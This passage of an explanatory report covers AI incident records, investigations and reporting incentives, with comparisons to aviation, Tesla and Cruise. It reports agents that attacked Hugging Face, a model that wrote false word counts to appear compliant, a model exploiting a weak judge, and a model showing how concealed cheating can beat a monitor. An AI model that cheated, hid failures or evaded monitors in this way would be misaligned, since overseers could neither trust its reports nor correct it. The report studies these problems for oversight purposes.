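| Regulator | Enough to judge whether a company broke the rules | Leaks; companies may record less | EU: logs of high-risk systems on request, once those rules apply. California: a short incident report |
| Independent investigator | Everything, including the model | Puts many secrets in one place | No right specific to AI |
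| Court | Whatever is relevant to the dispute | Sweeps in unrelated people's data | Broad powers to order disclosure |
| Researchers | Many comparable records, without names | Someone may work out the names | No right specific to AI |
| Public | The cause, the harm and what has changed | Reveals weaknesses that nobody has fixed | California: yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |

The injured third party has a weaker right to see the record than most, despite having one of the strongest reasons to see it. The timber supplier can't use EU privacy law to get the furniture maker's log, because that law protects people, not companies. The EU's new product liability law wouldn't help a company with an unpaid invoice either, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data. That law treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December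 2026. It lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Giving claimants more access to records could also lead companies to keep fewer of them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, warns that product liability for software may make companies' collection of incident records even harder. A presumption against a company that fails to produce evidence partly offsets this, because a missing record then also counts against the company.

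### The gatekeeper

Flight data monitoring could easily have become a way for airlines to discipline pilots. In the US programme, an analyst who reviews a steep descent sees the airport and the measurements but not the crew's names. Only a gatekeeper, usually a pilot from the union, can link the flight to its crew. If the analyst needs an explanation, the gatekeeper contacts the pilots and passes on what they say without identifying them. The regulator receives aggregate data.

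A large company could copy the airlines' gatekeeper arrangement for employees who work with agents. Its analysts might see that someone approved a payment within two seconds, but only an employee representative could find out who. But pilots had unions strong enough to negotiate such terms, and many office workers don't. The arrangement also gives an injured passenger no access to the records, though it helps the airline learn from its own flights.

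### Cockpit recordings after an accident

After a plane crash, investigators need to know who was flying and what the crew said. In the US, these investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The board can compel companies to produce evidence. Airlines and manufacturers may contribute experts to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers.

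In return for this access, the law restricts the release and use of the most sensitive evidence. The NTSB may not publish a cockpit voice recording, and releases a transcript of the relevant parts instead. A judge can give the recording to the parties in a lawsuit only after reviewing it privately and deciding that they could not otherwise have a fair trial. The judge must then restrict its use. The parties also can't use the board's report on the cause as evidence in a claim for damages, though they can use facts its investigators collected.

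These limits exist because the recorder captures people talking at work, sometimes in the last minutes of their lives. A model's reasoning trace is not a private conversation, so there is less reason to shield it. The parts of an agent's record that most need protection are text written by people, such as the emails in the furniture maker's mailbox, and details that would help an attacker.

Publication also carries a risk that aviation does not have, because agents can read what investigators publish. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face got their false belief about the scorer from the public paper on ExploitGym. A report that explains exactly how a monitor caught one agent could help another agent evade that monitor.

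### Crash data that belongs to the car's owner

US car rules start from ownership. The Driver Privacy Act, which the U.S. Code (2015) dates to 4 December 2015, makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. The U.S. Senate's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015) lists five situations in which someone else may retrieve it:

- a court or another authority with jurisdiction authorises it
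- an owner or lessee consents
- federal investigators need it for a safety investigation and do not disclose the owner's identity
- it helps emergency medical services respond to the crash
- researchers use it to study traffic safety and do not disclose the owner's identity

The exception for consent is wider than it sounds. An owner can consent by agreeing to a subscription that describes how the company will use the data, much as AI companies' customers accept terms of service that few read. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who need not have owned the car at the time of the accident, so an insurer that takes over a wrecked car could presumably give permission itself.

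A similar law for agents might make the furniture maker the owner of all the records of its runs, including the developer's copy. That would help a deployer get a reasoning trace that the developer would rather withhold. It would not help the timber supplier much, because the furniture maker would control the evidence and is the company the supplier might sue.

The Act also covers only the standard recorder, whose data does not include video. In a major lawsuit over driver assistance, the missing evidence was a much more detailed recording on the manufacturer's servers.

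### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot driver assistance ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away to pick up his phone.

Within about three minutes, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", according to Electrek (2025), whose account of the trial transcripts is highly critical of the company. The snapshot included video and data from the car's internal systems. Tesla's server confirmed that it had received the snapshot, and the car marked its own copy for deletion.

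Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that about two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family tried for years to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it did not have the data. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the police and turned to a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. That October, five and a half years after the crash, he searched a copy of one computer's contents and within minutes found the key data, along with Tesla's confirmation of receipt.

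Tesla told the court that the data had been on its servers the whole time and that it had failed to find it. One of its engineers had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server's copy. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it. Whether or not Tesla withheld the data intentionally, the plaintiffs could not check its statement that the data was gone.

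Both sides relied on the snapshot once they had it. It showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned the driver, and Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) discusses the allegations of deleted data in connection with the punitive award, though nobody can know how much they influenced the jury. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). In July, three state attorneys general asked an appeals court to overturn or reduce it (iFeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元*, 2026).

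The plaintiffs got their evidence because the police had kept a metal box. An agent that runs on rented servers leaves no such hardware behind, so if every company deletes its log of the wrong payment, the timber supplier can't hire someone to recover it from a chip.

Independent access can also help a manufacturer. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said that Autopilot was on, and the woman's family sued (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB opened an investigation that month (Transport Topics, 2026, *NTSB News Updates*). The agency found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This finding is more convincing from the NTSB than it would have been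 from Tesla, though it does not settle whether the car's design was defective.

### Six days at OpenAI

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, so outside investigators have to negotiate access with the company they are investigating. The agreement that let METR and Redwood Research examine the attack on Hugging Face is the best documented example.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

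Within those limits, they had unusually good access. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI used its right to redact non-public information to limit the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces, while the private version had more than 100. It also gave feedback, such as on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

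METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh experience would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings and believe the exercise set a strong precedent.

OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts when pressed for more evidence, after a check suggested that the first set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

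Critics object that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions, can cut material from the report and decides whom to invite next time. They also consider three people and six days far too little for an incident of this size. GovAI is less critical. It says voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

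The narrow scope seems a more serious problem than the redactions, because investigators can disclose that a company has removed something but can't report what they were never allowed to examine. The agents' first messages in May and the decision in June not to stop the test fell outside the agreed dates or questions. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report also left out the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents.

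### What a full investigation needs

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published its own list of what a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which asks for much more than the investigators got:

| METR's list | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
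| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had helped to break into another company, but it meant investigators could not test whether the model would do the same when given a task that was possible to complete, or do something worse. A secure room where outsiders could run the model under supervision would allow these tests while keeping the model contained.

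METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Ablation tests could be very expensive because they may require retraining a large model, so a developer could reasonably object to them except after the most serious incidents. Searching the training data should be much cheaper, and might show whether the developer had rewarded the same behaviour before.

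### Tiers, a board or a neutral holder

Giving different groups different parts of the record can widen access. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* proposes telling the public whether the developer has paused access to a model, who is investigating, why, and when the next update will come. Independent evaluators and officials might receive much more detail. For the wrong payment, the timber supplier could see the entries about its own invoice, a regulator could see a redacted log, and an investigator could see the exact input.

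Companies could adopt access tiers now, without a new law or agency. But someone has to decide who belongs in each tier and confirm that the record exists. If the manufacturer does both, a claimant is in the same position as the Benavides family.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. With a legal right to records, models and witnesses, the agency could investigate without a company's invitation and ask questions the company would rather avoid. It would also need its own computing budget, and preferably analysis models from a developer not involved in the incident.

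A board could investigate only a fraction of incidents. With five teams, each taking three months per investigation, it could complete 20 a year, fewer than half of the 44 incidents that METR documented in a single report in May 2026. It would have to choose cases for their severity or for what investigators could learn from them, and leave incidents like the furniture maker's payment to someone else.

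A board also cannot make anyone follow its advice. After a midair collision killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. In late July 2026, the NTSB complained that Congress had left for its summer recess without acting on a final bill.

Among current AI laws, the EU's come closest to providing an investigation board. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation after an incident. In the US, members of both parties introduced a bill on frontier AI oversight in July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's title mentions independent evaluation and reporting. Evaluating a model is useful, but it is different from finding out why a particular agent caused harm.

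A neutral record holder would be an organisation that stores copies of preserved records and releases them under fixed rules. It would not need to investigate anything. If Tesla's cars had sent each collision snapshot to such a holder as well as to Tesla, the plaintiffs could have asked a court for the second copy. The holder would need secure funding, would be a target for thieves and spies, and could release only what companies had sent it.

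Encrypting the records would make theft less dangerous. The holder could store them without being able to read them, while the developer, the deployer and a public authority each held one share of the key. If any two shares could open a record, the two companies could investigate a routine fault without the authority. The authority could open a record with either company's help, so neither company could block it alone. If both refused, the authority would need a court order against only one.

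A cheaper version would store only a digest of each record, with its date and the companies involved. The record could still be lost, but the Benavides plaintiffs would have had early proof that the snapshot existed.

These arrangements suit different incidents. A board makes sense for something like the attack on Hugging Face, where the cause may lie in training and the lessons affect the whole industry. The timber supplier needs something more modest. If someone shows that an agent probably caused them a loss, a law could entitle them to make the companies involved preserve the relevant records and hand over the entries about that person's transaction. Most claimants could then find out whether they had a case before paying for a lawsuit, and the companies would not have to reveal the rest of the run.

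## Does protection from punishment lead to better reporting?

A right to see records doesn't help someone who doesn't know that anything happened. The person who made the mistake is often the first to know about a failure, and may have good reasons to keep quiet. People in aviation have spent fifty years trying to weaken those reasons.

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

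The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

### How the protections work

When something goes wrong, a pilot, controller or mechanic can send NASA an account of it. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before they remove the details that could identify anyone. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and add the account to a public database. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The programme does not cover accidents or criminal offences, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with names attached.

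If the FAA learns of a mistake from a source other than the pilot's report, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove they filed the report in time. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes even when they think nobody noticed.

Airlines added their own programmes in the 1990s, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee reports to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. If all three accept the report, the usual result is extra training or another correction instead of a penalty.

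Flight data needed a different rule, because software finds the event whether or not the pilot reports it. Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would leave its voluntary monitoring programme unless they got written protection. The FAA first offered to give up only "punitive" uses of the data and keep "remedial" ones. Most commenters objected strongly, and the final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), dropped the distinction. The FAA now promises not to use the data in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

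In exchange, the airline must have an approved plan, correct the hazards it finds, and send the FAA aggregate data. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to make a necessary correction, lets a pattern of violations continue after a warning, or wilfully breaks the rules. An airline that loses approval loses protection only for data it collects afterwards.

Airlines needed protection from public disclosure as well as from the regulator. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2003) records that airlines had refused to let even aggregate data leave their premises because they feared the public would see it. The order therefore exempts the data from freedom of information requests. Congress later put similar limits into law in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44735*, and in 2024 extended them to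 other federal agencies that receive the data from the FAA.

Each protection has its own exceptions:

| Protection | What it promises | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| NASA reports | The FAA will not use the report in enforcement | Accidents and criminal offences |
| NASA penalty waiver | No fine or suspension | Deliberate violations; accidents; crimes; lack of qualification or competence; anyone the FAA found in violation in the previous five years; reports filed more than 10 days after the person committed or learned of the violation |
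| Airline action programmes | Correction instead of a penalty | Crimes; drug or alcohol use; intentional falsification; intentional disregard for safety; some late reports |
| Flight data rule | The FAA will not use the data in enforcement | Criminal or deliberate acts; unapproved programmes; evidence from other sources, such as inspections |
| FAA disclosure order and Part 193 | The FAA will not release the data | Anonymous summaries that explain a rule change or warn of a systemic problem; names of airlines with approved programmes; criminal or deliberate acts; dangers that remain uncorrected; threats to civil aviation |
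| Section 44735 | Federal agencies will not release voluntary reports or safety management data to the public | Information without identifying details; the NTSB's investigative powers |

Safety specialists call the underlying principle "just culture". People do not face punishment for honest mistakes that someone with their training could make, but they do for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Somebody still has to decide which of these an event involved.

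### Do people report more?

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Their employer received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so the increase reflects the combined effect of the protection and the duty to report.

NASA's programme has received well over a million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Its annual total grew from a few thousand in the early years to about 100,000. Some of that growth came from increased air traffic, electronic forms, and airlines forwarding reports from their own programmes, so immunity explains at most part of it.

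According to the FAA's 2003 order, the FAA and airlines changed checklists, training and air traffic control procedures after protected data on unstable approaches at particular airports revealed problems with them. The order says the programmes provided information that was not available from any other source.

As with NHTSA's crash reports, the number of reports depends on both how many events happen and what share of them people report, so it can't show whether flying has become safer. If mistakes fall from 1,000 a year to 800 while the share reported rises from 10% to 40%, the number of reports rises from 100 to 320. It would also reach 320 if mistakes doubled to 2,000 and people reported 16% of them. NASA warns that its database can't show how common a problem is, only that it happened at least as often as people reported it.

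The same difficulty appears in hospitals. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected the best-led teams to make the fewest medication errors. Their recorded error rates were higher, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting mistakes. A manager who rewarded the units with the fewest reports would therefore have favoured those where nurses were less willing to report errors.

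Protection from punishment also doesn't help when staff don't realise that they should report an event. US federal inspectors reported in 2012 that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Staff had not recognised 62% of all the harmful events as reportable, and had not reported another 25% even though they usually reported events of that type. Immunity could plausibly help with the 25%, but the 62% need clearer definitions, better training or automatic detection.

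There is fairly strong evidence that people who are protected from punishment disclose things that employers and regulators would otherwise miss. The evidence that this makes accidents rarer is weak. Any such effect depends on whether someone fixes the reported hazards, and no study has separated it from the effects of fifty years of other improvements in aviation.

### When the bargain fails

These programmes depend on trust between people who often have other disputes. American Airlines and its pilots' union started one of the first action programmes in 1994, but let it lapse in 2008 because they could not agree on how far it protected pilots from discipline by the airline. Pilots at Delta and Comair lost their programmes in the same period. The FAA's promise could not settle such disputes because it does not bind the employer.

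A programme can also fail if it protects people too generously, and it doesn't help passengers if nobody learns from the mistakes reported. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA's vague guidance on action programmes left them open to abuse, and that the FAA made little use of the reports to find national trends.

Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it can usually avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on dozens of Boeing 737s. It was supposed to ground the planes until it had inspected them, but it flew them another 1,451 times while an FAA supervisor knew and did not stop it. Six of the planes had cracks. Two FAA inspectors who had objected told Congress in 2008, and Southwest eventually paid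 $7.5 million.

Southwest had reported the problem, as the programme was designed to encourage, but the FAA did not check the correction. Any similar arrangement for AI companies would need someone other than the company's usual contact at the regulator to confirm that a dangerous agent had stopped running.

### Who is the pilot?

An agent's failure has no obvious equivalent of a pilot. Four candidates might know about the furniture maker's wrong payment, and each would have a different reason for staying silent:

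| Who might report | Main reason for silence | What protection could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wrote the scaffolding | Fear of dismissal or blame | Bar the employer from punishing an honest mistake | Loyalty to colleagues; doubts about what counts as an incident |
| Office manager who started the agent | Fear of blame for approving or missing the payment | The same | She may not know what the agent did |
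| Company | Lost customers, lawsuits and regulation | Waive fines or limit the use of a report in court | The commercial loss |
| Model | Training may have rewarded it for hiding failures | Reward honest reports separately | Mistakes that the model does not recognise |

The engineer and the office manager resemble the pilot most closely. They could lose their jobs, they may know things that no log contains, and reporting a mistake can harm them far more than it helps them. Aviation's rules would suit them well, with the usual exceptions for sabotage and lies. But a pilot could be hurt in a crash, so even one who fears punishment has some reason to report a hazard, while an engineer whose agent sends money to a fraudster is in no physical danger.

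Companies are a harder case. Let *q* be the probability that an incident becomes public anyway, *S* the cost to the company if it does, and *R* the cost of reporting it voluntarily. A company that cares only about money reports when

*q > R / S*

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $1 million in fines and $20 million in lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $60 million. The developer would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 35%. A safe harbour that waived the fine would lower that threshold to 33%, so it would barely change the developer's incentive to report. The same waiver would remove nearly all the cost of reporting for a pilot who would lose only a month's pay.

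The figures are invented, but they suggest three stronger measures. Raising the penalty for hiding an incident to $200 million would lower the threshold to 10%. Agent identifiers and independent records would raise *q*. If the regulator cut the commercial loss to $5 million by keeping reports confidential, the threshold would be about 8% with the original $60 million penalty.

Confidentiality therefore matters more to companies than immunity does, as the airlines' behaviour before 2003 suggests. It is also the concession that harms everyone else most, because customers can't avoid a dangerous product they don't know about. Anonymity works poorly too, because there are only a handful of leading AI developers and readers could probably guess which one had written a detailed report. A report of an unstable landing approach, by contrast, could come from any of dozens of airlines.

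### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. But the written report Cruise sent to NHTSA, and the one after it, described the collision and left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video and had relied on it instead of describing the dragging themselves, although a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had meant to deceive regulators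 in those meetings.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and in November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines were small for a company of that size, but losing the permits stopped its business, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis a year later.

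None of aviation's protections would have covered Cruise, because they exclude accidents and falsification. Cruise also had the video, so it did not lack a record. Its case supports a rule that gives regulators the relevant part of the record itself, so that they don't have to rely on the company's summary. It also supports punishing a misleading report more heavily than the incident it describes, because that raises *S* without raising *R*.

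Some evidence suggests that openness can benefit an organization even without immunity. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation. New claims fell by 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study of this change had no comparison group, so part of the fall may have had other causes, but the result gives some reason to doubt the assumption among some lawyers that every admission makes a claim more likely.

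### Safe harbours for AI companies

A safe harbour is a legal promise, under stated conditions, not to use a report against whoever filed it or not to penalise them. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours first is sensible, because nobody yet knows whether they would change developers' behaviour.

The idea already has some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor, points to NASA's programme and its limited immunity as a model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes safe harbours for developers that are reluctant to report because disclosure may increase their legal exposure. It also suggests that developers pay a bond before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. The bond would make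 it expensive for developers to stay silent without requiring a regulator to prove that they hid a particular incident, though someone would have to judge good faith.

The opposing view is that fear of liability is useful, because a company that could escape liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the harm. The timber supplier would also be right to object if the furniture maker's report to a regulator cancelled its debt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a proposed US framework, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for a developer's other duties and opposes a blanket safe harbour.

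These positions can be partly reconciled. A safe harbour can protect the report while still allowing action over the incident based on other evidence, as the flight data rule does. The FAA can't use an airline's own data to punish it, but it can send an inspector and act on what the inspector finds. For AI, a regulator could agree not to fine a developer on the basis of its report, while an injured party could still sue and ask a court for the original records. That would help victims only if the records survived, so developers should have to preserve them to qualify for the protection.

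Who receives the reports matters as much as the legal protection for reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares AI governance with other industries, argues that operators tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators tend to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions. It draws on earlier work that urges the EU to separate AI incident reporting from liability. No AI agency is like NASA in having both technical skill and no power to punish. NIST comes closest in the US, though the White House reportedly influences its AI centre.

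A pilot program could judge success by checking how many of the incidents discovered independently by outsiders, such as victims or auditors, the developer had already reported. It could not judge success by counting reports, for the same reasons as in aviation. If outsiders found 20 incidents and the developer had already reported 12 of them, its estimated reporting rate would be 60%. With so few incidents the estimate would be rough, but a rise from 20% to 60% would still be informative.

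### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI tested whether employees believe they can speak to outside investigators. The company had dismissed three people from its safety teams: Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

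The fired employees say OpenAI gave them different reasons. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the stated reason a pretext.

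OpenAI rejects this. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include continued access for outside evaluators. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that OpenAI's public statement did not give a more specific reason.

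Press reports suggest a possible reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and that it dismissed them after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room. After that arrest, the company might well have taken a suspected leak seriously. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. But people use disappearing messages for many innocent reasons, and a missing record doesn't prove a leak.

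Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can't produce messages that no longer exist. But an engineer who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be careful about talking to METR, even if that belief is mistaken. The three say that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied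 that the tests had to move quickly. If so, the employees reported the hazard, but the company failed to respond adequately.

Whistleblower law might not help the three. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, which leaves out outside evaluators such as METR. An employee reporting a danger must also have reasonable cause to believe that it is that severe. This is hard to judge when the state decided that the Hugging Face attack fell short of its reporting threshold. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but many alarming incidents may not breach the Act.

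Aviation's action programmes suggest a remedy, since an airline can't decide alone whether a report deserves protection. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could agree in writing, before an investigation starts, on what employees may share and through which channel. A panel with an independent member could then review any proposal to dismiss someone who had served as a contact. OpenAI could still protect its model designs, and employees would know in advance what they could share. An approved channel that kept its messages would also have given both sides the evidence they now lack.

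### Training models to confess

A developer can apply a similar bargain to the model itself. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

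During training, the model receives one reward for the quality of its main answer. A separate reward model scores its confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for admitting it. This is more generous than NASA's waiver for aviation reports, which excludes deliberate violations.

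In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote an incorrect word count after each sentence to make the letter appear to comply. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, and not from an attempt to mislead. Hospital staff have a similar problem when they don't recognise an event as reportable.

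The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, so their true accuracy fell. An equally weak judge scored its confessions, but they became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. The researchers think telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent false story. They call the work a proof of concept, and the training was small-scale.

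A mathematical model helps to explain why separating the rewards might matter. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, considers a developer that withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches an agent cheating. Let *d₀* be the chance of catching open cheating, *dₖ* the chance of catching concealed cheating, and *c* the cost of concealment as a share of the reward. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating whenever

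*d₀ − dₖ > c*

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Suppose also that cheating earns the full reward if undetected and nothing if caught, but concealment deducts 5% of the full reward in either case. On average, open cheating then earns 10% of the full reward and concealed cheating earns 65%. Training would push the agent towards concealment, and the developer would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

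Hochberg's alternatives are to remove the reward for cheating or to reward the agent for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. If the agent knows a task is impossible, the reward for reporting this would have to exceed 65% of the full reward in this example. The developer would also need to check some of the reports, or the agent might learn to call difficult tasks impossible. OpenAI is adding such rewards for models that correctly identify broken tasks, which is relevant because impossible tasks preceded the Hugging Face attack.

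Confessions leave the reward for cheating in place, so they reveal misbehaviour without preventing it. Rewarding honest reports gives the agent a better option than cheating. The two could work together, but Hochberg's result is theoretical, and real training is more complicated than his equations.

For the furniture maker, a confession would have been a useful trigger for saving the run. If the agent had been required to check its work against each instruction, it might have reported, seconds after the payment, that it had never found the account in the register. But it might also have repeated its mistake and reported that the supplier was new. The firm should therefore save the run whenever the agent confesses to a problem, and should never delete a run because a confession reports no problem.

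A developer could also easily break its promise not to penalise confessions by accident. If it later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise in training, admitting a failure would lower the model's reward, and the next version could learn not to report failures. Pilots can read the FAA's rule and complain when the agency ignores it, but with a model, the first sign of a broken promise might be a fall in confessions, which the developer could mistake for a fall in failures.
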